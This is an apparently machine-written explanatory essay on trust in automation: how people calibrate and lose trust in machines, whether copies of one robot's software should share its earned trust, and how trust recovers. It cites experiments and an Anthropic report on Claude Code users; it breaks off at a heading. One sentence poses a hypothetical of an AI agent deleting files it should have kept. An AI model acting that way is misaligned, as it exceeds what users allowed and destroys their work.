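# Trust in autonomous machines: how it is earned, how it is lost, and whether identical copies can share it

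## What does it mean to trust a machine, and when is that trust well placed?

Researchers who study trust in automation ask why people rely on some machines and reject others, and whether they have good reasons to. They first studied autopilots and factory controllers, and now also study robots and partly automated cars. In a typical experiment, they pair a person with a machine and track how the person's trust changes as the machine succeeds or fails. Engineers can copy software exactly, which raises the further question of whether the trust one machine has earned should extend to its copies.

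Suppose a mobile robot has carried heavy parts beside one factory crew for six years without hurting anyone. The crew no longer looks up when it passes. The owner buys a second robot of the same model, copies the original's software into it, including everything the original learned on the job, and sends it to a crew in another building that has never worked with either machine. How closely should the new crew watch the copy in the first week? Checking every lift takes time and may be unnecessary, but if they trust the copy as much as the first crew trusts the original, somebody could get hurt.

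### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter. Workers behind a steel fence don't need to trust the robot on the other side with their safety, because nothing it does can reach them.

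Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, writing in 1995 about trust between people, instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor that party. This is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Lee and See fit such definitions into a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, and reliance is the behaviour, such as delegating a job to the machine or leaving it unchecked. *Trust Us*, a paper on how these two much-cited definitions relate, adds that a person weighs trust against perceived risk before forming the intention. So the new crew might trust the copy as much as the original crew trusts the original, and still watch it more closely because their aisles are narrower.

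Risk is one of several factors that affect whether people who trust a machine rely on it. Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, report work suggesting that operators used automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves and took manual control otherwise, though a later study with a more highly automated system did not find the same pattern. They also note that researchers have mostly studied trust through its supposed effects on behaviour, without measuring the attitude directly. This weakens the evidence, because a busy operator may leave a machine alone only for lack of time to check it.

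Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the machine, namely how well it would perform if someone relied on it. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Overtrust exceeds trustworthiness, and undertrust (Lee and See say "distrust") falls short of it. As an example of overtrust, Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of undertrust, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Ordering people to use a machine does not cure undertrust. Lewis and colleagues note that operators may "creatively disable" a compulsory device they do not trust.

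Trust can also be poorly matched to a machine in ways that a single overall level would not show. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between more and less capable machines, and "specificity" for how closely that trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A crew with high functional specificity might trust the robot's steering and doubt its gripper. A crew with high temporal specificity would start watching the robot again when the floor is wet. Moving the software to another building changes the circumstances more than a wet floor does.

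The outcome alone does not show whether someone's trust was well placed, since an unreliable machine can work by luck for a long time. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between a day safari, with no chance to call home, and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the feeding and summon help. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, then failed on three consecutive days. The cat died if the participant had gone on safari on those days. While the robot was working, participants' trust rose quickly and they checked less often.

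Ullrich and colleagues interpret this as growing overtrust, using the decision to use the robot as a measure of trust. That interpretation is a little harsh. Three faultless weeks are some evidence of reliability, and the participants could not have known that the experimenters had scheduled a failure. The scenario was also imaginary, so no real cat was at risk. Still, this is the pattern to worry about in the factory, because people check less the longer a machine works well, and so have fewer chances to notice that something has changed.

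### Where trust comes from

Hoff and Bashir divide trust in automation into three layers, according to the summary of their review of the field in *Do you still trust me?* (Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, 2020). Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to accept vulnerability to automation. Situational trust is their willingness to accept it in a specific context. Learned trust consists of the attitudes they form toward a system from earlier experience with it or from the present interaction.

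Gibson and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how learned trust can change. Over six rounds, 49 students lent real money to a partner who ran a virtual maze and earned more. The partner was either a person or a Nao, a humanoid robot. It repaid the promised amount in the first three rounds, less in the next two, and the promised amount again in the last. Averaged over both kinds of partner, reported trust rose at first and then fell by more than it had gained. The changes also varied with how trusting a participant was in general, so the layers of trust are not independent. Disposition seems to matter most before people have dealt with a machine. Gibson and colleagues cite earlier work in which it affected judgements of trustworthiness before an interaction but not after long exposure.

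Six safe years produced learned trust, and that is the layer at issue for the copy, because copying software does not change the new crew's temperaments or the hazards of their building. Hoff and Bashir's account ties learned trust to experience with "the system". Once a system can have copies, that phrase could mean either the machine in the aisle or everything that runs the same software.

The good experience was other people's, with a different robot, so the new crew must decide both whether the two robots are alike and what to make of someone else's account. The original crew would face only the first question if the owner sent them the copy. In the study by Ullrich and colleagues, reports of other people's experience had little effect on participants, or only a brief one, compared with what they had seen for themselves. The study tested reports, not copies, but it gives some reason to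 doubt that a good written safety record would reassure the new crew for long, or that a bad one would keep them wary for long.

Lee and See sort the bases of trust into performance (what the machine does and has done), process (how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within their intent). They also describe how people may infer something about how a machine works from its good performance, and may estimate its future performance from an understanding of how it works.

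Together, those two inferences outline an argument for sharing trust. The original robot's six years support a belief about its software, and that belief supports an expectation about the copy. Either inference can fail. Much of the record may be due to the original crew, who learned early to keep their feet out of the robot's path. Or the software may be as good as it looks, but the copy may face situations in the new building that the software has never met. Lewis and colleagues distinguish conventional automation, which performs only the actions its designers programmed, from autonomous robots, which can respond to situations their designers did not anticipate. A track record is a weaker guide to situations it does not include, and autonomous robots will meet more of those.

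### Types, units and copies

Philosophers call the ambiguity in "the system" type-token ambiguity. *HRI ethics and type-token ambiguity* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) borrows the distinction from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who applied it to signs. The English word "the" is a type, and each "the" printed on a page is a token. Similarly, a driver talking about a car can mean the make and model, or the particular car that made last summer's trip across the country.

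For machines, the type is the design and software that many of them share, and a unit is one particular robot, vehicle or running program. A copy is a unit that runs the same software as another unit, including the same learned parameters, which are the numbers that training or experience has set inside the program. Two robots of the same model therefore stop being copies as soon as one learns something the other does not. Some machines do not fit this scheme well. Arnold and Scheutz suggest that Amazon's warehouse robots, which share information and navigate together, are better described as one system with many parts than as many robots.

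Arnold and Scheutz want designers to anticipate how people will respond to a machine that is both a type and a token, without trying to settle what a robot really is. These responses differ. People who use Siri, Apple's voice assistant, understand that it will answer a friend's question in much the same way as their own. But some owners of Roomba vacuum cleaners, and some soldiers who had worked with bomb-disposal robots in Iraq, wanted their own damaged machine back rather than a functionally identical one. Attachment is not the same as trust, but these cases show that people can care which unit they have even when another would work just as well.

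Copying carries over the code and the learned parameters, by definition. Memory of particular events and people is optional. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a care robot that has learned the movements a person prefers when getting help out of the bath. It could pass that knowledge to many other robots almost at once, which they suspect people may find creepy. They nonetheless recommend transferring important information and history to a robot's successor where users need it. Several other things stay behind:

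- The body and its wear. The copy has its own motors, brakes and sensors. New brakes may be better than old ones, but the original may have adjusted its driving to the old ones.
- The surroundings. A remembered map of the original building is of no use in the new one, and could do harm if the software went on using it.
- Permissions. Door access, network accounts and clearance to work near people come from whoever runs a site, and that person has to decide again for the new machine.
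- History with a particular person. The copy may hold data about six years with the original crew, but it was not there. Arnold and Scheutz observe that scratches and wear are physical evidence that this object, and no replacement, was present at a shared event.

The original crew's habits also belong on this list. Over six years, the crew learned things about the robot that are not in its software.

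### Two versions of the proposal

The suggestion that copies should share trust combines two claims. The evidential claim is that one copy's track record, meaning its observed successes and failures and the conditions in which they occurred, is evidence about how the other copies will perform. The psychological claim is that people who trust one copy will extend their trust to the others. Engineers can test the evidential claim by observing the machines, while the psychological claim requires experiments on people. Either could be true without the other. People will undertrust new copies if they judge each one from scratch even though all the copies perform alike, and they will overtrust new copies if they extend their trust to ones that perform worse in new conditions.

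The proposal that identical machines can share trust seems to have no single source, and the writers who came closest to it were mostly addressing other questions. An early candidate is Scheutz's *Teach one, teach all* (2014), which Arnold and Scheutz cite for the point that one robot's learning could pass quickly to all the others. That is a claim about skill. A 2017 paper, *Spoken Instruction-Based One-Shot Object and Action*, develops a method for teaching a robot through spoken instructions, after which other agents with the same architecture can have the new knowledge immediately. If robots can share skills this way, the grounds for trusting one might extend to the others, but that is a further step, and a mistake in the lesson would spread just as fast.

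Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, comes closer to both versions, although his subject is emulated human brains, or "ems", rather than robots programmed by engineers. He assumes that people can scan a brain, run it on a computer and copy it cheaply, and then applies standard economics and other sciences to the world that would follow. A new copy begins with the memories and mental habits of its source, but their experiences then diverge. He writes that ems can get a good picture of their future lives by watching older copies in the same jobs, which is a small-scale example of the evidential version. He also expects ems to trust their clan, the set of all copies of one human, more than people now trust their families or identical twins. Clan reputations, he expects, would promote trust between clans and the firms that employ their members.

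In Hanson's account, clans have more than their reputation at stake. They buy into firms and serve as units of liability, so the group presumably stands to lose when a member does bad work. A fleet of copied robots has no such stake unless an owner or manufacturer takes it on. The account is also a forecast from stated assumptions, so it can suggest how shared trust might work but cannot confirm that people would behave this way.

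The evidential idea appears again in *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a speculative essay about a world of human clones. If a clan is prone to coeliac disease, its members know to watch for it from birth because earlier members have had it. The essay also cautions that what a clan learns about itself may not apply to outsiders. Among robots, an outsider could be a unit with the same body but older software.

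People commonly trust other people by category. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom others trust because of the education and regulation behind the role, often without knowing anything about the individual. They add that such indirect trust depends on how strong the links are between people who have the experience and people who need it, and on whether people can relate the situations others have faced to their own. In the factory, that would mean letting the new crew talk to the original one and ask whether, in six years, anyone had stepped out in front of the robot from behind a stack of pallets.

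## Is trust in machines really earned slowly and lost quickly?

Most researchers who have tracked trust in a machine from one moment to the next report that a failure lowers it by more than a success raises it, but the evidence supports this only for repeated tasks where errors do little harm. People also give machines a good deal of trust before the machines have done anything for them, and they sometimes keep following a machine they have just watched fail. If failures outweighed successes everywhere, one accident could wipe out much of the trust the factory robot built up in six years, and any trust extended to a copy would be fragile.

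### Trust measured trial by trial

Later studies often start from an experiment that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which could be set to automatic or controlled by hand. They completed ten training trials and fifty experimental ones over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021). Trust rose mildly while a pump worked reliably and dropped sharply on trials 26 and 40, when the pump failed to respond accurately.

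Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings, in which trust after a trial depends on trust after the previous trial, on the plant's output, and on whether a fault occurred. A stripped-down version would be:

T(t) = φT(t − 1) + aP(t) − bF(t)

Here T(t) is trust after trial t, P(t) is the plant's performance and F(t) is the size of any fault, while φ, a and b are numbers the researchers estimated from the ratings. Because a share φ of the old trust carries over, one fault lowers trust for several trials. If φ were 0.8, a one-point loss would shrink to 0.8 of a point after the next trial and 0.64 after the one after that. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a dissertation that also used a simulated pasteurisation plant, reports similar effects spread over several trials. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*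 (Raeth and Reising, 1998), which adapted Lee and Moray's equation for fighter pilots, reports that adding more distant trials to the equation did not improve its fit. An operator's current trust apparently already reflected what had happened earlier.

The experiment had only two faults in fifty trials, so it cannot show whether people react strongly to failures in general or only to rare, surprising ones. A related 1996 study by Muir and Moray, *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, also used a simulated pasteuriser. FORRT's catalogue lists one attempt to replicate it, which failed in 2021. Muir and Moray were studying how trust develops, so the failed replication does not directly undermine the sharp drops that Lee and Moray saw, but it is a reason to look for the same pattern in other tasks.

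*User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017) used a different task with more frequent failures. Its 21 participants, mostly university students, played quality inspectors in a drinking-glass factory. Their only information about each glass was a warning light from an automatic monitor. After deciding whether to pass a glass or examine it, they saw its true condition and rated their trust in the monitor on a seven-point scale. Each person judged 30 glasses with each of four monitors, which were right 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Yu and colleagues then rescaled each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1.

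A single failure lowered trust by 0.17 on average, two in a row by 0.32 and three in a row by 0.58. Runs of successes raised it by less, and the gain levelled off at about 0.20 after four or five. Yu and colleagues conclude that each further failure in a run lowers trust more than the one before, but their averages show this only for the third failure, which lowers it by another 0.26. The second lowers it by 0.15, slightly less than the first. Runs of three failures were also rare. If errors were independent, even the worst monitor would misjudge all three glasses in any given set of three less than 3% of the time.

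Two features of the design probably exaggerate the asymmetry. Everyone used the perfect monitor first, so they compared the later ones with a flawless one. Also, a person who rates a monitor 6 out of 7 can raise that rating by only one point but lower it by five. Yu and colleagues excluded successes that came after a rating had reached the top, which reduces this second problem.

A failure also reduced trust less the longer a participant had been using a monitor, an effect that Yu and colleagues call the inertia of trust. Gains from successes grew over roughly the first nine trials, peaked between about the tenth and the eighteenth, and then shrank as ratings settled. By the end of the 30 trials, average trust rose almost linearly with a monitor's accuracy, though this trend is based on only four monitors. Trust drifted downwards for the 70% monitor but not for the 80% monitor.

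### How much more does a failure cost?

Yang and colleagues provide the best measurement, because they separated the machine's performance from the person's own. They showed 75 adults a series of 150 pictures, then tested them on 40 pairs, each with one picture from the series and one lookalike. Participants first chose from memory. An automated aid then recommended left or right, and the participants made a final choice and saw whether it was correct. After each pair they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants in the 70% group therefore saw 12 failures in 40 trials, compared with two in 50 for Lee and Moray's participants.

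| Participant's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

(Two other combinations occurred too rarely to analyse.)

The cleanest comparisons hold the participant's own answers fixed. When both answers were wrong, bad advice lowered trust by 4.2 points and good advice raised it by 1.6. When both were right, bad advice lowered it by 3.7 and good advice raised it by 1.2. These differences are medium-sized by the usual standards of psychology (Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations, was 0.66 and 0.62). So even when failures are common, one failure lowers trust roughly as much as three successes raise it.

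The other rows of the table show that people judged the aid partly by things it did not control. Bad advice reduced trust more when the participant followed it and got the answer wrong than when they kept their own right answer, although the advice was equally bad in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias. Good advice increased trust more when the participant would otherwise have been wrong. Yang and colleagues also expected bad advice to reduce trust more when the participant had known the answer, but the evidence for that was only marginal.

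Even if each failure lowers trust three times as much as a success raises it, trust in a good machine can grow, because it succeeds often enough for the small gains to outweigh the large losses. At that ratio, trust would hold steady in a machine that was right 75% of the time, fall in a worse one and rise in a better one. This crude calculation ignores the ends of the scale, but it fits the results for the monitors in the drinking-glass experiment, where trust fell at 70% accuracy and held up at 80%. It also fits the picture experiment, where trust at the end, after the fortieth pair, averaged 81.6 in the aid that was right 90% of the time, 73.8 at 80% and 56.6 at 70%.

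A simple model can reproduce both the asymmetry and the inertia. Yang and colleagues describe earlier work that represents trust by a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. In a model of this kind, a person keeps a running total of successes and another of failures, and their trust is the success total divided by the sum of the two. Suppose a success adds one to its total and a failure adds three. Someone who starts with totals of 6 for successes and 4 for failures has trust of 0.60, which a success raises to 0.64 and a failure cuts to 0.46. Someone with a longer history, at 60 and 40, also has trust of 0.60, but one failure cuts it only to 0.58. Failures change trust more than successes do because they are weighted more heavily, and each event changes it less as the totals grow.

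The "earned slowly" half of the saying has weaker support. In the drinking-glass experiment, participants' trust in each of the three imperfect monitors started at around 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, before the monitors had any record. Trust in Ullrich and colleagues' cat-feeding robot also rose quickly. People seem to trust a new machine at first and then adjust that trust with experience, so a machine that has worked well for a month has earned only part of the trust people have in it.

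### Bad news about institutions

The best-known statement of the asymmetry concerns trust in the people who manage hazards. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, asked people how different news about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its management, and found that bad news had a much greater effect than good news. He called this the asymmetry principle, meaning that trust is much easier to destroy than to create.

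Slovic gave several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to earn. Bad events such as accidents are easier to notice because they happen at a particular time, while a good safety record builds up gradually. Bad events also carry more weight once people notice them, and people tend to find sources of bad news more credible. Distrust also reinforces itself, because people who distrust an institution avoid it and so miss experiences that might change their minds.

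Not all of Slovic's argument carries over to machines. Visibility cannot explain the results of Yang and colleagues, whose participants received the same kind of feedback after every pair. Distrust can also increase people's contact with a machine. In one experiment in Lee's dissertation, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Operators who keep watching will see the machine's successes as well as its failures. Slovic's argument does apply in full if they switch the machine off and work by hand, because they then see neither.

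Prior beliefs could also explain the original finding. Many people already dislike nuclear power, so bad news may move them more because it agrees with what they think. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tested this with a questionnaire on genetically modified food completed by 396 people in Britain. Negative events again had more effect than positive ones overall, but participants who were clearly for or against the technology interpreted events in line with their existing views. The pattern looked like a general tendency to weigh bad news more heavily only among people with intermediate attitudes. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) likewise found evidence, in two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, that people's initial trust matters as well as whether the news is good or bad.

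Prior attitudes therefore explain part of the asymmetry, but not all of it. Participants in the picture experiment began with fairly favourable views of automation and still lost more trust from bad advice than they gained from good, which prior attitudes cannot easily explain. A strong prior attitude in favour of a machine should reduce the trust lost when it fails. The original factory crew has such an attitude after six years, while the new crew is closer to Poortinga and Pidgeon's undecided respondents, for whom bad news still counted for more than good news.

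### Abandoning an algorithm after an error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm aversion*, asked whether people hold errors against an algorithm more than against a person. In a series of experiments, they gave participants forecasting tasks, such as predicting how well applicants to a business school would later do there. Participants could earn money for accuracy, and chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. The human was sometimes the participant and sometimes someone else. Before choosing, some participants saw how the model's forecasts had turned out, some saw the human's results, some saw both and some saw neither.

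The model forecast more accurately than the human, but it still made mistakes. Participants who had watched it perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. They were put off much less by the human's mistakes, which were often larger. Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance algorithm aversion, and the people who showed it earned less money as a result.

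These experiments measured a choice, so they concern reliance more directly than trust. They also gave participants an alternative to the algorithm, which the trial-by-trial studies did not. A participant in the drinking-glass experiment who lost faith in the monitor had nothing else to consult. When people can turn to a human forecaster instead, even a modest loss of confidence may make them switch, and they then stop seeing the algorithm do well.

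Participants in the research by Dietvorst and colleagues also tended to think that human forecasters were better than machines at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. People who believe that a machine cannot learn will expect it to repeat any error it makes, which gives them a reason to stop using it that doesn't apply to a human colleague who makes a mistake. The belief is often correct for software with fixed parameters, and it would apply equally to every copy.

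People also lose trust in other people. In Gibson and colleagues' lending game, the fall in trust was an average over human and robot partners. But a loss of trust may change behaviour more when the partner is a machine. *The dynamics of trust*, which compares automation with human partners in simulated process control, found that trust and task allocation were related in the same way for both, but less strongly for human partners. An operator may let a colleague continue after a loss of trust that would lead the operator to take over from an automatic controller.

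### Failures that cost little

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) found that a robot's earlier failure did not change whether people followed it in a simulated emergency. A mobile robot guided each of 26 participants to a meeting room, performing badly on the way for half of them. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway, an alarm went off, and the robot pointed participants towards an exit they had not used before. They could have left through the door they had come in through, but all 26 followed the robot, including those who had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in.

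The participants may have trusted the robot too much, which is worrying for an evacuation robot. But people can also follow a machine they doubt when they have seconds to decide and no better idea, and some participants may have assumed that a university would not let them come to harm. The experiment therefore does not show that the robot's earlier failure left their trust intact, but it does show that lower trust, if that is what they had, may not protect people. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar case from earlier work by Parasuraman and Riley, in which participants kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure.

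In their own experiment, Freel and colleagues varied how bad an error was and when it happened. They recruited 364 people online and asked them to imagine being either military operators looking for threats or social media moderators protecting teenagers. Everyone viewed 14 images with labels from a supposed AI classifier. The classifier either made no mistakes or mislabelled one harmless image as a danger, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Another 117 people had already sorted the possible errors into severe and minor. Participants rated their trust once, after the last image, on a scale from 1 to 5.

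Minor errors made no visible difference to trust, which averaged between 3.24 and 3.30 regardless of when they occurred, compared with 3.26 and 3.40 in the two groups that saw no error. The gap between those two groups gives some idea of how much these averages vary by chance. Severe errors lowered trust. "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one," one participant wrote. Trust averaged 2.98 when a severe error came first and 2.72 when it came last.

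So the same failure rate, one mistake in 14, lowered trust in a classifier either considerably or not at all, depending on what the mistake was. Freel and colleagues also argue that people were less forgiving in the military scenario, because the differences between individual conditions were statistically significant only there. Their overall analysis gives this claim little support, since the scenario had no significant effect, either alone or in combination with severity and timing. With about 23 people in each of 16 conditions, the study could easily have missed a real difference in the social media scenario.

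The finding on timing seems to conflict with the drinking-glass experiment, in which late failures reduced trust less than early ones. But Yu and colleagues recorded the drop in trust right after each failure. Freel and colleagues asked about trust only once, at the end, when 13 correct answers had followed an early error and a late one had only just happened. Both results could hold for the same person, who might react less to a late failure and still end with lower trust because nothing has happened since to rebuild it. Freel and colleagues also cite two robot experiments with conflicting results. In one, failures at the end of a task did more damage, and in the other, severe errors at the beginning did. How trust recovers once a machine starts working again is a separate matter, but it affects any single measurement of trust.

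### Differences between people

People vary a lot in how they respond to the same failure. In the picture experiment, when bad advice turned a participant's right answer into a wrong one, ratings fell by an average of 5.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.6. A loss one standard deviation above the average was therefore nearly ten points, while one the same distance below was close to zero. By the end, ratings also varied most for the least reliable aid, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points, against 15.0 for the most reliable one.

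It is less clear why some people's trust changes more than others'. Yang and colleagues measured each participant's general propensity to trust automation beforehand. It helped predict how much they trusted the aid at the end, but not how much their trust changed after a success or a failure. This suggests that more trusting people start with higher trust but adjust it by the same amount as others. In the lending game, however, changes in trust did vary with how trusting a participant was. The tasks were very different, and neither study was large.

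Lee found lasting differences in how operators acted on their trust. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and an individual bias for each operator accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in their use of the three automatic controllers. In another experiment, those biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation. Two operators could therefore lose the same amount of trust after a fault, but one would take over by hand while the other left the controller running.

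### How experienced users supervise AI agents

Laboratory participants use a machine for an hour, or at most a few days, but software companies can observe people for much longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with AI agents, which it defines as AI systems with tools that let them act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Its most detailed figures come from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval.

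People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets both increases as a change in how people supervise. Newcomers check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting.

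Interruptions mostly seem to reflect attention rather than distrust, so these figures need not be contradictory. When Anthropic had its Claude model sort the reasons for a sample of interruptions, the most common one, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An experienced user may trust the agent with routine edits and also know where it tends to go wrong, a fine-grained kind of trust that Lee and See call functional specificity.

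The gradual rise over hundreds of sessions is consistent with slowly earned trust, and Anthropic describes it as a steady accumulation of trust. Sarkar (2025), whom the company cites, also found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code that an agent had written. But several other things could produce the same curve. As Anthropic points out, the default settings push newcomers towards approving every step, so some of the change may be people adjusting the product to their taste. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions whatever they thought of the agent. And users who gave up after a bad failure never reach 750 sessions, so those who remain are disproportionately people whose trust survived. The curve could therefore rise even if many users lost trust suddenly and left.

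The agents may also have been getting better. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less was therefore a reasonable response to better performance. Better models are probably not the only cause, though. The longest turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and they grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic suggests that heavy users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. The figure has since fallen somewhat, and the typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds throughout.

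On Anthropic's public interface for developers, humans had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people may watch complex work less closely without trusting it more. Lewis and colleagues raised the same difficulty about inferring trust from behaviour, but here it arises at a much larger scale.

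All of this evidence comes from one company's reporting on users of its own products, mostly programmers, who can test an agent's work by running it. The data also show more about how trust grows than how it falls. A field test of whether trust is lost faster than it is earned would have to follow individual users through a serious failure, such as an agent deleting files it should have kept, and measure how long they went back to approving every step.

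### What the asymmetry depends on

The asymmetry is best established when a person uses an imperfect aid many times, learns the result at once and loses little when the aid is wrong. Even then, its size depends on whether the error led to a bad outcome and how long the person has used the machine. The three-to-one ratio is not useful for more serious errors. In the factory, it would mean that the crew's trust recovered from an injury after three safe lifts, which nobody would expect. The experimental machines were wrong between 10% and 30% of the time in most conditions, whereas the factory robot has hurt no one in six years. People may learn much more from the first failure of such a reliable machine than from one more success, so giving that failure more weight need not be a bias.

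Whether a loss of trust changes what people do depends on their alternatives. Forecasters who could turn to a human dropped the algorithm, but people in a smoke-filled building followed the robot. A factory crew is usually closer to the forecasters, because they can slow the robot down, keep their distance or carry the parts themselves.

The findings on familiarity and prior attitudes also suggest that the two crews would react differently to the same event. After six years of good experience with the original robot, its crew may well blame a badly stacked pallet if the robot clips a shelf. The new crew has no such history with the copy, so they are likely to lose more trust if the copy makes the same mistake in its first week, even though both robots run the same software.

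## Can a machine win back trust after it has failed?

A machine that works well again can regain most of the trust it lost, if people see it do so. Apologies, promises and other statements help much less. Trust is hardest to regain when people cannot tell that the machine has improved, or when they have stopped using it and no longer see how it performs.

### Recovery through good performance

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, had 326 people bet on a robot arm that had to drop a plastic bottle into a bin. Before each of three videos, participants staked $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 5. The researchers combined these answers into a perceived reliability score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). The first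 video showed a success, a failure, or a failure followed immediately by a success. The other two always showed successes, and afterwards participants judged the robot once more without betting.

A video showing only a failure lowered the score by 1.64 points on average. When the robot failed and then finished the job in the same video, the score rose by an amount not detectably different from the rise after a plain success. By the end, 95% of participants favoured the robot over the coin with a confidence of at least 3. Those who had seen a failure-only video gave the robot a slightly lower final score than everyone else, 3.88 against 4.58. But they had seen one fewer success, so the gap may not be a lasting effect of the failure.

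Two good runs convinced most participants that the robot was reliable. One reasoned that "the error from the first attempt has been resolved", but nobody had fixed anything. Participants did not know that a person was steering the arm by remote control in every video. Violette and colleagues caution that this confidence might not survive another failure. They also measured perceived reliability rather than trust, and participants who misjudged the robot lost $2 but did not risk injury.

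*The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) found that trust recovered after errors in a simulated medical X-ray task. Participants received advice that supposedly came from an AI system, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect at first, then imperfect, then perfect again. Participants' trust, their use of the advice and their estimates of its reliability all rose, fell and recovered. They trusted the expert most and the novice least, but forgave all three to the same degree. An earlier pair of experiments, *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (2022), also found no difference in forgiveness. Participants in its X-ray task still underestimated the advice, judging it right about 77% of the time when the true figure was 90% or 100%.

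People may be as forgiving of a machine as of a person, yet still switch to the person when one is available. This could explain why participants in the X-ray task were equally forgiving of machine and human advisers, while Dietvorst and colleagues found algorithm aversion. Each participant in the X-ray task had only one adviser, whereas Dietvorst's participants could switch from the model to a human.

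### An aid that improved without regaining trust

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, found a case where good performance did not restore trust. An automated aid advised participants on which colour dominated an image. For one group, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, yet their trust in it declined. Dalhousie University, where the researchers work, reports that trust kept falling throughout, even after the aid became perfect. In a second experiment, reliability rose from 70% to 100% and trust increased.

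The extra weight people give to failures cannot explain this by itself. The earlier model treats trust as running totals of successes and failures, with each failure counting as three. If someone starts with totals of 6 successes and 4 failures and the aid improves steadily, their trust in the model falls from 0.60 to about 0.31 after 50 trials, then climbs back to 0.50 by the end, but the participants' trust did not climb at all.

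That calculation assumes that people notice each success. Rittenberg and colleagues did not tell participants directly whether the aid had been right. According to the university's account, people may have learned early that the advice was poor, stopped checking it, and so missed the improvement. Two follow-up experiments only partly support this explanation.

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) used a similar task but asked for an answer both before and after the aid's recommendation, which showed how often people changed their answer to match it. Among the 80 participants analysed, trust stayed roughly level whether the aid was getting better or worse. People tended to switch to the aid's answer more often as it improved and less often as it deteriorated. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but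 the difference between them was.

So these participants had not given up on the aid, but they may not have noticed that it had improved. A more accurate aid disagrees with people mainly when they are wrong. If people feel less sure of their wrong answers, they will switch to the aid's answer more often, even if their opinion of the aid hasn't changed.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, then gave another 80 people the correct answer after every trial. Trust still did not follow reliability. Participants whose aid started out perfect trusted it more throughout, even in the last 50 trials, when their aid was right half the time and the other group's was always right. A lack of feedback therefore cannot fully explain this, and first impressions seem to matter a great deal. The size of the effect is less certain than the published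 test suggests, because the analysis seems to treat repeated ratings from one person as ratings from different people.

### Why recovery was easy in one task and not in another

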